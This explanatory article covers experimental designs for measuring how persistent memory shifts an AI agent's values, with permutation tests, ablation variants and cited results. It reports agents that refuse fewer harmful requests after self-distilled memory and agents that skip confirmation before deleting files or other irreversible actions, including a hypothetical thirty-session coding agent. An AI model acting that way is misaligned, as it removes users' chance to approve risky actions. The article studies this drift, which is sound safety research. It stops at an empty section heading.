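# Shuffled, Ablated and Yoked Memory Conditions in Experiments on AI Agent Value Change

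## Agents with memory and the possible causes of a change in their values

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as answering a message, editing a file or calling an outside service, and reads the result before choosing the next one. Many agents also have a memory, which is text saved in one session that the model reads in later ones. Memory lets an agent follow a user's preferences without the user having to repeat them. It can also change what people would call the agent's values, such as how readily it refuses a harmful request or how often it asks before doing something irreversible.

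Researchers usually look for a change in an agent's values by comparing the agent with a copy whose memory is empty. A difference between the two shows that memory matters, but not which feature of the memory is responsible. Three experimental conditions can help identify that feature. In the shuffled condition, the experimenter reorders the memories. In the ablated condition, the experimenter deletes one category of them. In the yoked condition, one agent receives the history that another agent's choices produced. Few experiments have used any of these conditions to study values, and most of the closest evidence concerns tool use, task habits and personality scores.

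### How an agent with memory works

The language model inside an agent is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so the model retains nothing from one session to the next. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls such models "stateless" for this reason. Anything an agent carries over from an earlier session has to reach the model as part of its current input.

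A memory system adds material saved from earlier work to the model's input. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), divides this process into three operations. Formation selects material worth keeping from a session, such as tool outputs, reasoning and feedback. Evolution merges the new material with what is already stored, which can involve combining duplicates, resolving conflicts and discarding what seems useless. Retrieval selects the stored material relevant to the current task and adds it to the model's input. Some systems retrieve once, at the start of a task, and others retrieve repeatedly. The simplest systems load everything in the store.

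With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, developers keep an agent's memory on their own infrastructure and decide where and how to store it. This makes experiments easier because a researcher can reorder the memory, delete from it or copy it into another agent without changing the model.

Some notation will save words later. An *event* is something that happened to the agent, such as a request, a tool result or a message, before anything records it. A history is a series of events e1, e2, …, eT. An *entry* is one stored item, such as a note, a transcript or a summary, and the *memory store* M is all the entries that the agent can load or retrieve at a given moment. A writing step, which covers both formation and evolution, builds the store one event at a time from an empty start:

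M_t = write(M_(t−1), e_t), with M_0 = ∅

After all T events the result is M, or write(e1, …, eT) for short. The old store is an input to the writing step, so what the agent wrote on Monday can affect how it records Tuesday's events. The same language model usually does the writing too, and in some recent systems it decides when to write. Lam and colleagues describe agents that treat adding, updating, deleting and retrieving entries as actions like any other. They warn that an agent that keeps summarising its own summaries may gradually distort the facts in them, a process they call semantic drift.

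All of this assumes that the weights stay fixed, but some agents also retrain themselves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested several models that had trained on data they had generated themselves, and every one scored worse on safety tests afterwards. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) is about moving what a model has picked up in context into its long-term parameters, so the line between memory and training may become less clear.

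If an agent's weights θ and its prompt p (the standing instructions it always receives) do not change, its history can affect its behaviour in a later test only through its memory store M. A researcher who controls M therefore controls the whole influence of the past. In an agent that also retrains, history acts through both M and θ, so deleting an entry from the store would not remove its effect on the weights. "The same agent without memory" also becomes ambiguous, since the original weights and the current weights may well behave differently with an empty store.

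### The drift score

Nobody can read an agent's values off directly, so a study needs a working definition. Take a fixed set of value tests, such as moral questions or simulated tasks in which one action is more cautious than another, and let S(θ, p, M) be the agent's average score on them. The *drift score* is the difference that the memory store makes to that average:

V(θ, p, M) = S(θ, p, M) − S(θ, p, ∅)

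A drift score of zero means that the agent scores the same on average with and without its memory. The average has to cover repeated trials because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

Shao and colleagues ran a comparison of this form, using refusals as the score. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through software repair tasks for three rounds and distilled strategies from its own attempts, with no change to its weights. The agent refused 99.4% of the harmful coding requests in their test before this process and 54.4% with the strategies in its input. The rate of successful attacks rose by less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so many of the requests that the agent no longer refused did not lead to one. A drift score based on the refusal rate, which is closer to a measure of values, would be more than twice as large as one based on the attack rate, which is closer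 to a measure of harm.

A model's stated positions and its actions can also change by different amounts. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and safety requests, had them debate another model for several rounds, and then asked again. They also gave the models tasks in which picking one action over another implied a stance. After the debates, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in only 24.9%, but their actions changed at nearly the same rate, 40.6% and 40.0%. A questionnaire alone would have made GPT-5 look far less stable than Claude. These experiments took place within single conversations, without memory that persists across sessions, but they rely on the same kind of comparison, between models with and without the accumulated context. The percentages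 count changes in either direction, whereas V is signed, so opposite shifts cancel. Some answers would also change on a second asking without any debate, so the baseline for these percentages is slightly above zero.

Comparison agents can also be given neutral memories instead of an empty store. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used this baseline to test whether stored signs of a user's personality, such as impatience or thrift, shift the settings an agent chooses when it calls a tool, in situations where those traits are irrelevant. Across eight models, agents chose degraded settings in 38% to 83% of cases with the biased memories and in 5% to 12% with the neutral ones. The second range is useful because an agent with any memory has more text in its context than a fresh agent does, and that alone may account for some of a drift score. However,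 the study measured tool settings, which can hardly be called values.

### Changed values, changed habits and changed readings

If V is clearly different from zero, the agent's values may have changed in the ordinary sense, so that it now gives something less weight than it did before. Two less interesting explanations are also possible.

One possible cause is habit. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that when a new task closely resembles the task in a retrieved record, the agent's output often closely resembles the recorded output. They call this experience-following. An agent that once deleted an old branch of code without asking may do so again because the new task resembles the earlier one, without any wider change in its values.

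An agent's behaviour can also change because its memory gives it new information about the situation, even if its values stay the same. If the memory store contains good evidence that a particular user finds questions a nuisance, an agent that respects that user's wishes exactly as much as before should ask fewer. Similarly, a waiter who stops offering the wine list to a customer who doesn't drink has not changed his values.

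Carefully chosen tests can narrow down the possible causes. Habit is a less likely explanation when a task is unlike anything in the memory store, and old evidence is a weaker reason for the agent's behaviour when the task involves a different user or much higher stakes. Dabas and colleagues designed their scenarios so that the stored traits do not apply, which also makes the old evidence a weak reason. Even so, these tests cannot rule out that the agent took one user's remark as evidence about users in general.

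Reading the agent's reasoning doesn't help much either. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) scores models' written reasoning against a fixed scheme of values, and reports that cues about a user's persona in stored memory shift that reasoning by roughly 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations, depending on the model. This is about as close to values as the measurements get, but the paper limits its claim to the reasoning a model expresses, as opposed to hidden cognition. Geng and colleagues give a similar caution about both answers and actions. A drift score is likewise best read as a fact about behaviour on a set of tests, and the deeper explanation for that behaviour remains open.

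### Thirty sessions with one user

Even after the drift has been measured, its cause is still unknown. In a hypothetical example, a developer uses a coding agent for thirty sessions, and at the end of each session the agent writes a note that it will load in all later sessions. A researcher then gives the agent a fixed set of simulated tasks in which it would be sensible to ask the user before going ahead. A fresh copy of the agent asks in 90% of them, while the agent with thirty notes asks in 55%, so V = −0.35.

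The example is invented but plausible. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) found that agents that had been told to stop asking for confirmation during trivial clean-up jobs later skipped it in high-stakes simulated tasks.

The *content* of the memory store may explain the change. In session 4 the user said "no need to check with me", the agent recorded this as a rule, and any agent that loads a store containing the rule will check with the user less often. On this account, it doesn't matter when the note was added or which agent's sessions produced it.

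The change may come from the order of the notes. Perhaps the early sessions included many close calls in which asking a question prevented a mistake, and the late ones all went smoothly. If the model gives most weight to the notes it reads last, it will treat asking as a waste of time. The same thirty notes in a mixed order might have left it asking nearly as often as a fresh agent.

The cause may instead be the agent's own part in producing the history. In session 5 the agent happened not to ask, nothing went wrong, and it recorded a success. That note made it slightly more likely not to ask in session 6, which led to another success and another note. If the agent had asked in session 5, session 6 would have been different, and its memory store would very probably have been different by session 30. The user did nothing to start this drift; the agent's choices led to events that reinforced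 those choices.

All three accounts predict the same −0.35. The fresh agent lacks the content, the order and the self-made history, so comparing against it cannot show which account is right. Running the comparison on more tasks would only measure the same ambiguous gap more precisely. Published comparisons have the same limit. In one *MemEvoBench* (2026) test, the researchers removed a memory store they had built to resemble one shaped by earlier bad experience, and unsafe answers became substantially rarer. This is good evidence that the store caused the difference, but it doesn't indicate which property of the store was responsible.

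The causes can also interact. The remark in session 4 may have mattered only because it came early enough to set off the run of unasked successes, so the −0.35 may not divide into three separate shares.

### Changing the store or changing the history

To separate these causes, an experimenter can intervene at two points. A *read-time manipulation* changes the finished memory store M just before the test. A *write-time manipulation* changes the events e1, …, eT and has the agent form its memories again. The two are easy to confuse and can give opposite results.

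After the remark in session 4, the agent wrote "user does not want confirmation questions". In session 9, with that note loaded, it deleted some files without asking for confirmation and wrote "removed directly, as the user prefers". By session 30, a dozen notes state the preference in some form. If the experimenter intervenes at read time, deleting only the note from session 4 before testing the agent, the other notes still state the preference. The agent then asks for confirmation in perhaps 58% of the tasks, and the remark appears to have had almost no effect. If the experimenter instead intervenes at write time, removing the remark from the events of session 4 and having the agent go through the sessions again, no note mentions the preference, and the agent asks in perhaps 88% of the tasks.

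Both results are correct, but the two deletions test different things. Deleting the entry at read time tests whether the current store needs it to produce the drift, which an engineer hoping to repair a running agent would want to know. Deleting it at write time tests whether the drift would have arisen if the user had never made the remark. Someone asking where the drift came from wants the write-time result, and could be badly misled by the read-time one.

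The same distinction applies to order. For any reordering σ, the read-time version measures V(θ, p, σ(M)) and the write-time version measures V(θ, p, write(σ(e1, …, eT))). The two are equal if the agent copies each event into memory word for word, because shuffling the events and shuffling the copies produce the same text. They generally differ if the agent interprets, merges or summarises events in the light of earlier entries. Write-time experiments also take more computation, because the agent has to write its whole store again for every variant. Even from identical events, it will not write quite the same notes twice, so the experimenter needs several runs of each variant to distinguish the effect of the manipulation from noise.

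The shuffled condition keeps the same entries or events but changes their order. The ablated condition removes one category of entries and keeps the rest of the store. The yoked condition, named after a control in animal psychology, keeps the history the same but varies whether the agent's own choices produced it.

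## Shuffling memories to test whether order matters

A shuffled condition can show whether the coding agent's drift of −0.35 depends on the order of its thirty sessions or the order of the notes it wrote about them.

### The null hypothesis

A permutation σ puts a list into a new order. Let Σ be the set of permutations that the experimenter is willing to use. At read time, when σ applies to the finished memory store, the null hypothesis is

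V(θ, p, σ(M)) = V(θ, p, M) for every σ in Σ

At write time, when σ applies to the events and the agent writes its notes afresh, it is

V(θ, p, write(σ(e1, …, eT))) = V(θ, p, write(e1, …, eT)) for every σ in Σ

V here means the average over unlimited trials and, at write time, unlimited rewritings, so two measured scores can differ even if the null hypothesis is true. The score of the agent with an empty store is the same on both sides and cancels out. A researcher can therefore run the test on raw scores, and needs that agent only to work out how much of the drift depends on order.

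The null hypothesis can hold even when the agent has drifted a lot. If the coding agent asked for confirmation in 55% of tasks whatever the order of its notes, the drift of −0.35 would need an explanation other than order. The null hypothesis can also hold when the effects of shuffling cancel out. A new order might make the agent ask more often before deleting files and less often before sending messages, leaving the average unchanged. Researchers who care about such differences should define a separate score for each kind of task before they start.

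### What the experimenter reorders

Researchers use "shuffling" for several different operations. The simplest is to reorder the entries in the prompt without changing their wording or dates. This takes little work, because the agent doesn't have to rewrite anything.

The experimenter can also leave the notes in place and swap their dates. Suppose a January note records the remark "no need to check with me", and a March note records a request to ask before any deletion. Swapping the dates makes the permission the more recent instruction. A sensible agent should then ask less often, because a newer instruction normally replaces an older one. A change in behavior after the swap may therefore show that the agent reads its memory well, and does not necessarily mean that its values are unstable.

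In an event replay, the experimenter gives the agent the recorded events in a new order and has it write its memories again, with its own earlier notes in view. In a live rerun, the agent instead carries out its old tasks again in a new order. It may act differently and get different results, so the events can change along with their order. A live rerun is closer to deployment, but it mixes the effect of order with the effect of the agent's own choices.

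A constrained shuffle of entries or events limits Σ to orders that make sense. For example, a user's complaint about a deletion must come after the deletion. The experimenter might reorder items only within a session, move whole sessions as blocks, or reverse the order of the sessions while leaving each one intact. Moving whole sessions keeps causes before their effects if the sessions are self-contained. If a later session depends on an earlier one, the experimenter can list that pair and discard any shuffle that reverses them.

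These constraints reduce the number of possible orders. Thirty notes can be arranged in about 2.65 × 10^32 ways, but four blocks can be arranged in only 24, and reversal produces only one alternative to the original order.

### The permutation test

A permutation test compares the score under the actual order with the scores under random ones:

1. Before seeing any results, choose the allowed orders, the value tests and the direction that will count as extreme.
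2. Test the agent with the actual order, using a fixed number of trials for each task. Call the score V_0.
3. Draw K orders at random from Σ and test each of them in exactly the same way, which gives V_1, …, V_K.
4. Count the shuffles with a score at least as extreme as V_0. Call this number b.
5. Calculate p = (1 + b) / (K + 1).

The 1 in the formula stands for the actual order, which is one of the K + 1 orders in the comparison. If the null hypothesis is true, nothing distinguishes the actual order from the others, so V_0 is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 scores and has a 1/(K + 1) probability of being the most extreme. Leaving out the 1 would allow p = 0, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

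The formula also limits how small p can be. With 19 shuffles, the best possible result is

p = (1 + 0) / (19 + 1) = 0.05

so 19 shuffles can never give a p-value below 0.05. Twenty can reach 0.048, and 99 can reach 0.01. A researcher who has no direction in mind might double the one-sided p-value, in which case 39 shuffles can only just reach 0.05 and it takes 40 to go below it.

Constrained shuffles may allow too few orders to produce a low p-value. Three blocks can be arranged in six orders, including the original, so p can't fall below 1/6, or about 0.17. With reversal alone, the minimum is 0.5, so a test that uses reversal needs several independent histories. If order doesn't matter, each history is equally likely to score higher forwards or backwards, so the probability that all five of five histories score higher in the predicted direction is (1/2)^5, or about 0.03.

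Suppose the researcher tests the coding agent on 99 shuffles of its notes. The agent asks for confirmation in 72% of tasks on average across the shuffles, compared with 55% in the actual order, and two of the shuffles produce a rate of 55% or lower. Then p = 3/100 = 0.03. The average drift under shuffling is −0.18, so about half of the original −0.35 depends on the order of the notes. That estimate is more informative than the p-value, which would also be small for a trivial difference if the measurements were precise enough.

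Reusing the drift score that prompted the investigation would bias this test. Researchers tend to investigate agents with unusually large scores, some of which are large by luck, so they need to measure the actual order again alongside the shuffles. The orders also need equal numbers of trials. If a researcher runs the actual order once but averages ten runs of each shuffle, the actual order's score will be noisier and will look extreme too often.

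A large p-value doesn't prove that order is irrelevant, even in a big experiment. The coding agent might ask for confirmation in anything from 45% to 85% of tasks depending on the order of its notes, and the actual order might give 66%. Order would then matter a great deal, but the permutation test would give a large p-value because 66% is typical of the shuffled orders. Detecting the effect requires measuring how much the agent's behavior varies from one order to another.

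### Order variance and sampling variance

Some of the difference in measured rates between two memory orders comes from the randomness of the language model. If the coding agent's true rate is 55% and a researcher runs each of forty tasks once, the measured rate has a standard error of up to 7.9 percentage points. Two measurements of the same memory order could easily differ by ten points. With ten runs of each task, the standard error falls to 2.5 points at most.

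Repetition also makes it possible to separate the two sources of variation. If the researcher measures each order in n complete runs and averages them, then

variance between order averages = σ²_order + σ²_sampling / n

Suppose an experiment tests twenty memory orders with ten runs each. Runs of the same order have a standard deviation of 8 points, and the order averages have a standard deviation of 5 points. The variance between order averages is therefore 25. Sampling accounts for 64/10 = 6.4 of it, which leaves 18.6 for order, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. If order had no effect, sampling alone would give the averages a standard deviation of about 2.5 points.

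Event replay adds a further source of noise, the variation in the notes themselves. If the agent replays each order R times, and the researcher tests each resulting store n times, the formula becomes

variance between order averages = σ²_order + σ²_writing / R + σ²_answering / (R × n)

Testing one store repeatedly does not reduce the writing noise. The actual order needs fresh replays too, because the agent's original notes are only one of many sets it could have written. This soon takes a lot of compute. Replaying the actual order and 99 shuffles five times each, with thirty sessions per replay, requires 15,000 session-length writing steps.

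Published figures suggest that task order can cause more variation in results than the model's random sampling. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Controlled Process*, tested a controller that learns when an agent should retrieve, merge or discard memories. One of their benchmarks was ALFWorld, a set of 134 household tasks in a simulated, text-based home. Over five runs that varied both task order and sampling, the agent succeeded in 67.9 ± 2.1% of tasks. They attribute 1.8 points of variation to task order and 1.1 to sampling. These figures are consistent with being standard deviations, since the square root of 1.8² + 1.1² is 2.1. If they are, order accounts for about 73% of the variance. Running a single order a hundred times would average out nearly all of the sampling noise but would not measure the variation due to order.

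These numbers are only a rough guide. Jiang and colleagues don't define the ± or explain how they separated the two components. Five runs that change both at once can't separate them without further runs. Five runs also give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. If 2.1 is a standard deviation and the scores are roughly normal, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 6.0.

The experiment was also a live rerun, and the score counted successes during the stream of tasks. An order that put hard tasks first, when the memory was nearly empty, could therefore lower the score even if the final store was just as good. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Is One Score Enough?* that strong results during a stream may reflect task order, and they also test each version of the memory on separate tasks that never enter it. A drift score should likewise come from running every order to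 the end and giving each finished store the same tests.

### Experiments that reorder or regroup experience

Order can be expected to matter when an agent writes its own memory, because each update responds to the most recent task. In *The Past Is Prologue*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that such updates can overwrite useful knowledge or bias the final memory towards recent examples. They built a controller called Janus that sometimes compares the old and new versions of a memory on a sample of tasks and keeps the better one. With the model Qwen3-8B, one memory system scored 73.4% on a set of science questions when it accepted every update and 81.5% with Janus. Some updates evidently made the memory worse, so the quality of the final memory depends partly on where the stream of tasks stops. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of recency, because an update can be bad anywhere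 in the stream.

*Evo-Memory* (2025) compared easy-to-hard task sequences with hard-to-easy ones. The baseline agents' results varied substantially between sequences. ReMem, an agent that actively refines its memory, did well in both directions and reached a success rate of up to 0.94 when the hard tasks came first. Comparing two hand-picked orders can show that a system is sensitive to order, but not how much its results would vary across random orders.

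The most detailed evidence comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They had a language model distil a fixed collection of trajectories, which are records of earlier attempts at tasks, into written lessons, and varied only the schedule. The model processed the whole collection at once, processed each type of task separately, or updated its lessons batch by batch as a deployed agent would. On ALFWorld, memories built batch by batch scored 17 to 38 points lower than memories built in one pass. Processing each type of task separately also worked better than mixing them.

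Another experiment used 19 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI Stream, in which the model must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without memory. It then built a memory from the correct solutions to these same puzzles. It still solved 18 with a memory written in one pass, but when it updated the memory after every puzzle, it solved only 10 after ten rounds. The paper's abstract gives the failure rate as 54%, but the body and tables show that roughly 54% was the final accuracy, so the model failed on about 46%.

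Repeating the experiment reduced the gap from 42 points in the single comparison to 14. Over ten complete runs, accuracy averaged 70.0% with one-pass memories and 55.8% with updated ones, with standard deviations of 7.8 and 7.1 points. The smaller gap is still about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be noise. But because a single comparison can differ this much from the average, each schedule or order needs several runs.

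Part of the fall from 100% is probably a selection effect. Zhang and colleagues also examined a broader set of 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least once in ten attempts without memory. It averaged only 58.5% accuracy on these, so a model that has solved a puzzle once may well fail the next time even if nothing has damaged its memory. On this set, accuracy was 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten, a smaller but still real decline. The comparison between schedules avoids the selection problem because both used the same puzzles.

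To find which part of the updating process harms accuracy, the researchers then streamed the same puzzles in the same order but restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or change when it updated its memory. Each row gives its accuracy on held-out puzzles after 400 steps. With no memory, its accuracy was 38.6%.

| What happened at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Existing lessons visible, and the model could rewrite them | 43.2% |
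| Existing lessons visible, but the model could only add new ones | 50.0% |
| Existing lessons visible, and the model could add or delete but not rewrite | 64.0% |
| Existing lessons hidden, and the model could only add new ones | 70.0% |
| No lessons written, and the original solutions kept | 76.6% |

The difference between 50.0% and 70.0% bears most directly on whether order matters. In both conditions the model could only add lessons, but in the 50.0% condition it could read its earlier lessons while writing new ones, which is how early events can affect the record of later ones. The effect depended on the schedule. With batches of eight puzzles, hiding the earlier lessons lowered accuracy slightly, from 60% to 52% after 100 steps and from 58% to 56% after 200. Earlier lessons can help the model organise new material as well as mislead it. The three intermediate results in the table have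 no error bars, and the standard deviation for full rewriting was 6.8 points, so the small difference between 43.2% and 50.0% may not be real.

Zhang's web article about the same research, *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, gives an example of how rewriting can make a lesson less useful. An early lesson was to find the maximum of a measure such as size and edit the matching objects. After fifty rounds, the lesson still sounded sensible, but it had lost the one detail that made it useful, because it now referred only to the maximum of some numeric attribute without naming the attribute.

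This study has no true shuffled condition. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between schedules to arrival order, but one-pass and updated memories also differ in how the model groups its experience and how many times it rewrites the memory. To test order alone, they would have to stream the same trajectories in many random orders, keeping the batch size and number of updates fixed.

All of these experiments measured success at tasks, so they provide no direct evidence about values, though some of the damage could plausibly carry over to them. The researchers found that rewriting often removes the conditions under which a lesson applies. If rewriting did this to a note that allowed the coding agent to skip confirmation for temporary files, the agent could end up allowed to skip it for everything.

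### Position in the prompt and recency in retrieval

When an experimenter moves a note to the end of the prompt, the model reads it last, and the note also appears to describe the most recent event. Either could change the model's behaviour. The model may give more weight to text near the question, in which case the effect comes from the prompt's layout rather than the agent's history.

Dating the notes lets an experimenter separate the effect of their position from the effect of the history they appear to record. The experimenter prepares four versions of the memory store, combining original or reversed positions with original or reversed dates. If the agent's behaviour changes with the positions but not with the dates, position is the cause, and a developer could change that behaviour just by listing the notes in a different order. If it changes with the dates wherever the notes appear,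 the agent is responding to the apparent history. Without dates, the two effects can't be separated, because position may be the model's only clue to when things happened.

Many agents load only part of their memory, and the retrieval step can undo a shuffle. If the retrieval system sorts entries by date before adding them to the prompt, shuffling them in the store doesn't change what the model reads. The drift score will be the same for every shuffle, and the experiment will seem to show that order doesn't matter, even though the model read the entries in the same order each time.

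A system that favours recent entries can create the opposite error. In experiments on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, Zhang and colleagues used a limited memory that discarded its oldest entries first. Reordering the events for such an agent would change which entries survived, so the stores would differ in content as well as order. Systems that gradually give less weight to old memories, such as MemoryBank, which Jiang and colleagues tested, have a similar problem. MemoryBank's results varied the most of the four systems on ALFWorld (±3.4 points) but less than those of two others on ScienceWorld (±2.7), so the published figures don't show whether this design makes an agent more sensitive to order.

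Recording which entries the model reads in each trial shows whether shuffling changed what was retrieved. If every order leads to the same set of entries, any difference in behaviour comes from their arrangement. If the sets differ, the experimenter can load the entire store or shuffle only the entries retrieved under the original order. However, order may normally affect the agent through recency-weighted retrieval, which both options bypass. The effect is therefore also worth measuring with retrieval running normally, and the two results should be reported separately.

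### Histories that no longer make sense

A random shuffle can put "removed directly, as the user prefers" before any entry that shows what the user prefers. The agent might conclude that its memory is corrupted and ask for confirmation more often. The actual order would then look extreme in the permutation test just because it is the only one that makes sense. The result would show that the agent behaves differently when its memory doesn't make sense, which isn't what the researcher wanted to know.

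Constrained shuffles are the best protection, since they compare coherent histories with each other. They can't rule out subtler problems, such as a user who is friendly, then furious, then friendly again over three sessions with no explanation. Researchers can check for these by asking people, or another language model, to rate each shuffled history's coherence without seeing the agent's scores. If the less coherent histories produce systematically different behaviour, incoherence is probably part of the cause.

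Another check is to shuffle only memories unrelated to the value under test. An experimenter could leave every note about confirmation in place and shuffle a long series of notes about formatting or meeting times until they contradict one another. If the agent then asks for confirmation more often, a confused memory is enough to make it cautious. Shuffling the relevant notes would have to produce a clearly larger effect before the experimenter could conclude much about the order of those notes.

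Too many constraints on shuffling can also hide a real effect. If the drift began because an early success encouraged the agent to take a second risk, a rule that keeps every cause before its effect may preserve the sequence that mattered. With only a few blocks to move, the remaining orders may all resemble the original. It helps to report which orders were tested, for example "moving whole sessions made no detectable difference", because the agent might still respond to reordering within a session.

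### When order mattered earlier

Shuffling a finished memory store can show no effect even if order was crucial when the agent wrote it. The dozen notes that repeat the preference from session 4 support the same conclusion in any order. If the user had made the remark in session 28 instead, the agent might never have written most of those notes.

*Use and Disuse* (2026) documents something similar in an agent that worked on ALFWorld tasks. Early on, the agent searched for an apple and a potato and ran out of steps before finding either. Later it found objects of the same kinds and completed related tasks. The agent then revised its memory of the early failures, attributing them to how many steps searching took, and combined this revised account with its later experiences. The stored account of an early event therefore included information from later ones. Moving that account to the front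 of the prompt would not restore what the agent believed when it had experienced only failures.

The same paper describes a memory that lost detail over time. The record of a task involving a remote control at first included where the remote had gone. It then shrank to an item in a list of completed tasks, after which the episode's details no longer appeared. A store's record of an event can therefore depend on how long ago the event happened, and shuffling memories when the agent reads them can't restore information it has already discarded.

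Event replay can detect these effects, and a variation on it can help locate them. The researcher shuffles the events and has the agent write its memories again, once with its earlier notes visible and once with them hidden, as Zhang and colleagues did with their puzzles. When the notes are hidden and the agent can only add new ones, each note depends on a single event, so shuffling should change only the order of the notes, apart from random variation. If order affects the drift score only when earlier notes are visible, and shuffling the finished store has no effect, then order mattered because early memories influenced how the agent recorded later events.

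## Deleting categories of memories to test which content matters

If reordering the coding agent's notes doesn't change its drift, the cause may be the content of particular notes, such as the rule it recorded in session 4. The ablated condition tests this by removing one category of notes. A smaller drift score is evidence that the category contributed. An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because the remaining notes may be enough to produce the same drift.

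Developers already use ablation to test the parts of a memory system. For *Generative Agents* (2023), an early simulation of characters run by a language model, Park and colleagues removed the component that reflects on stored experience (cited in the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, 2026). The ablated condition instead removes stored content and leaves the system's mechanisms running.

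### Four kinds of ablation

Suppose the experimenter sorts every entry in the memory store M into one of n categories, C1 to Cn. The ablated condition then has four variants.

| Variant | Store at the test | What the variant tests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one | M without Ci | Whether the drift depends on the category when everything else is present |
| Keep only one | Ci alone | Whether the category produces drift by itself |
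| Add one | An empty store plus one new entry | Whether an entry of this kind can produce drift at all |
| Replace with filler | M with irrelevant entries in place of Ci | Whether the drift depends on the category's content, apart from the space it takes up |

Keeping one category and adding one entry can produce stores of the same size, but the entries have different origins. A kept entry comes from the agent's real history, and the agent wrote it with its earlier notes in view. An added entry may come from a short separate session or from the experimenter. Adding an entry therefore tests what such an entry can do, but gives weaker evidence about what a similar entry did in a particular long-running agent.

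Deleting a category of memories and testing it alone can give opposite results. For example, a note that describes the staging server as "another scratch folder" may have no effect alone, but it could matter a great deal alongside a note that allows the agent to empty scratch folders without asking.

*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) used several of these variants together. GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-Max had to choose one of six actions, such as vetoing or deferring, and the correct choice depended on one field in the agent's recorded state. Both models chose correctly every time when given either the full state or the decisive field alone. They were right in 3.3% of cases with only the surrounding context, and in less than 2% with a decisive field taken from another event. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-32B, removing the decisive field reduced accuracy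 from 99.8% to 3.7%.

These results agree unusually well, partly because the decisive field in the first test contained the code of the correct action. An agent's real notes rarely have such clear effects. Jia also measured whether models follow a prescribed action, which isn't a measure of values.

### Fixing the categories in advance

Thirty notes have more than a billion possible subsets, and some will by chance appear to cause the drift. The experimenter therefore needs to define the categories before testing any ablated store. For the coding agent, the categories might be the user's instructions, records of the agent's actions and their results, general lessons the agent has drawn, and facts about the project.

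Some notes fit two categories. For example, "Removed directly, as the user prefers" records both an action and a preference. If the experimenter counts it as an action record, deleting the user's instructions will leave the preference in the store. The experimenter can handle these cases with a written rule, such as splitting the note in two.

Two people, or a person and a language model, should then label the entries separately without seeing any drift scores. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading. If each puts 21 of the thirty notes in one category and nine in another, they would agree on 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance:

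κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Agreement on 28 notes gives κ = (0.933 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.84, which most researchers would accept.

The scoring needs similar protection. Jia fixed the correct action for each test before any model answered. Dabas and colleagues had a language model write the rules for scoring tool settings. They gave the model the available settings and a description of the expected behaviour, but not the memories or the user's request.

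Reliable labels don't always predict behaviour. Liang and colleagues had a model rate 599 notes on a five-level scale for how broad a permission each one stated. Two other models' ratings were within one level of the first model's on at least 94% of the notes. Notes in the three narrowest levels still led to unsafe actions 79.1% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the broadest. Deleting only the broad notes would therefore have left most of the danger in place.

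Categories also differ in size, and a large one may seem important merely because deleting it removes a lot of the agent's memory. If the user's instructions fill twelve notes, it makes sense to compare deleting them with deleting twelve notes chosen at random from the rest.

### Prompt length, retrieval and neutral filler

Deleting entries shortens the prompt, and that alone may affect the model's behaviour. If the twelve notes make up 40% of the coding agent's memory, deleting them leaves much less text before the task.

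Deletion can also change which other entries the model reads. Suppose the agent retrieves the five notes most relevant to its task, and three of them concern confirmation. After the experimenter deletes those three, the system still retrieves five notes, so three lower-ranked notes replace them. One might describe an earlier accidental deletion and make the agent more careful. The experimenter would see less drift and attribute the whole reduction to the missing confirmation notes.

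*Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) proves that if every run in this kind of system retrieves the same number of memories, the results can't determine how much credit any memory deserves. For example, suppose each retrieved note adds a fixed amount to the score and the agent always reads five. Raising every note's contribution by 0.01 and lowering the agent's starting score by 0.05 would predict exactly the same results. The experiment can compare notes with one another, but it can't measure how much any note adds compared with having no note.

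*Neutral filler* is a set of irrelevant entries, matched in length and format, that the experimenter puts in place of the deleted ones. For example, "User does not want confirmation questions" might become "user keeps project screenshots together", with the same date and position. If the filler is added to the store before retrieval, the system will probably retrieve other notes instead because the filler is irrelevant. It is therefore better to retrieve from the original store and swap the text just before the model reads it.

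Plain deletion is still worth testing, because a developer repairing the agent would probably do that. Comparing deletion with and without filler separates the effect of the notes' content from the effect of a shorter prompt and changed retrieval. If the drift is −0.35 with the full store, −0.12 with filler and −0.05 after plain deletion, the content of the deleted notes accounts for 0.23 of the reduction, and the shorter prompt and changed retrieval account for another 0.07. Saving the prompt from each trial lets the experimenter check that the deletion took effect, since ablation switches can fail.

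Filler is never certain to be neutral. A note about keeping files tidy may suggest a careful user, and a long run of trivial notes may lead the model to attend less to the whole memory. The experimenter can have someone screen the filler for anything that bears on the value tests or contradicts the remaining notes. The experimenter can also use several independently written sets of filler, because a result that depends on the set is weak evidence about the deleted category.

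### Redundant categories and the Shapley value

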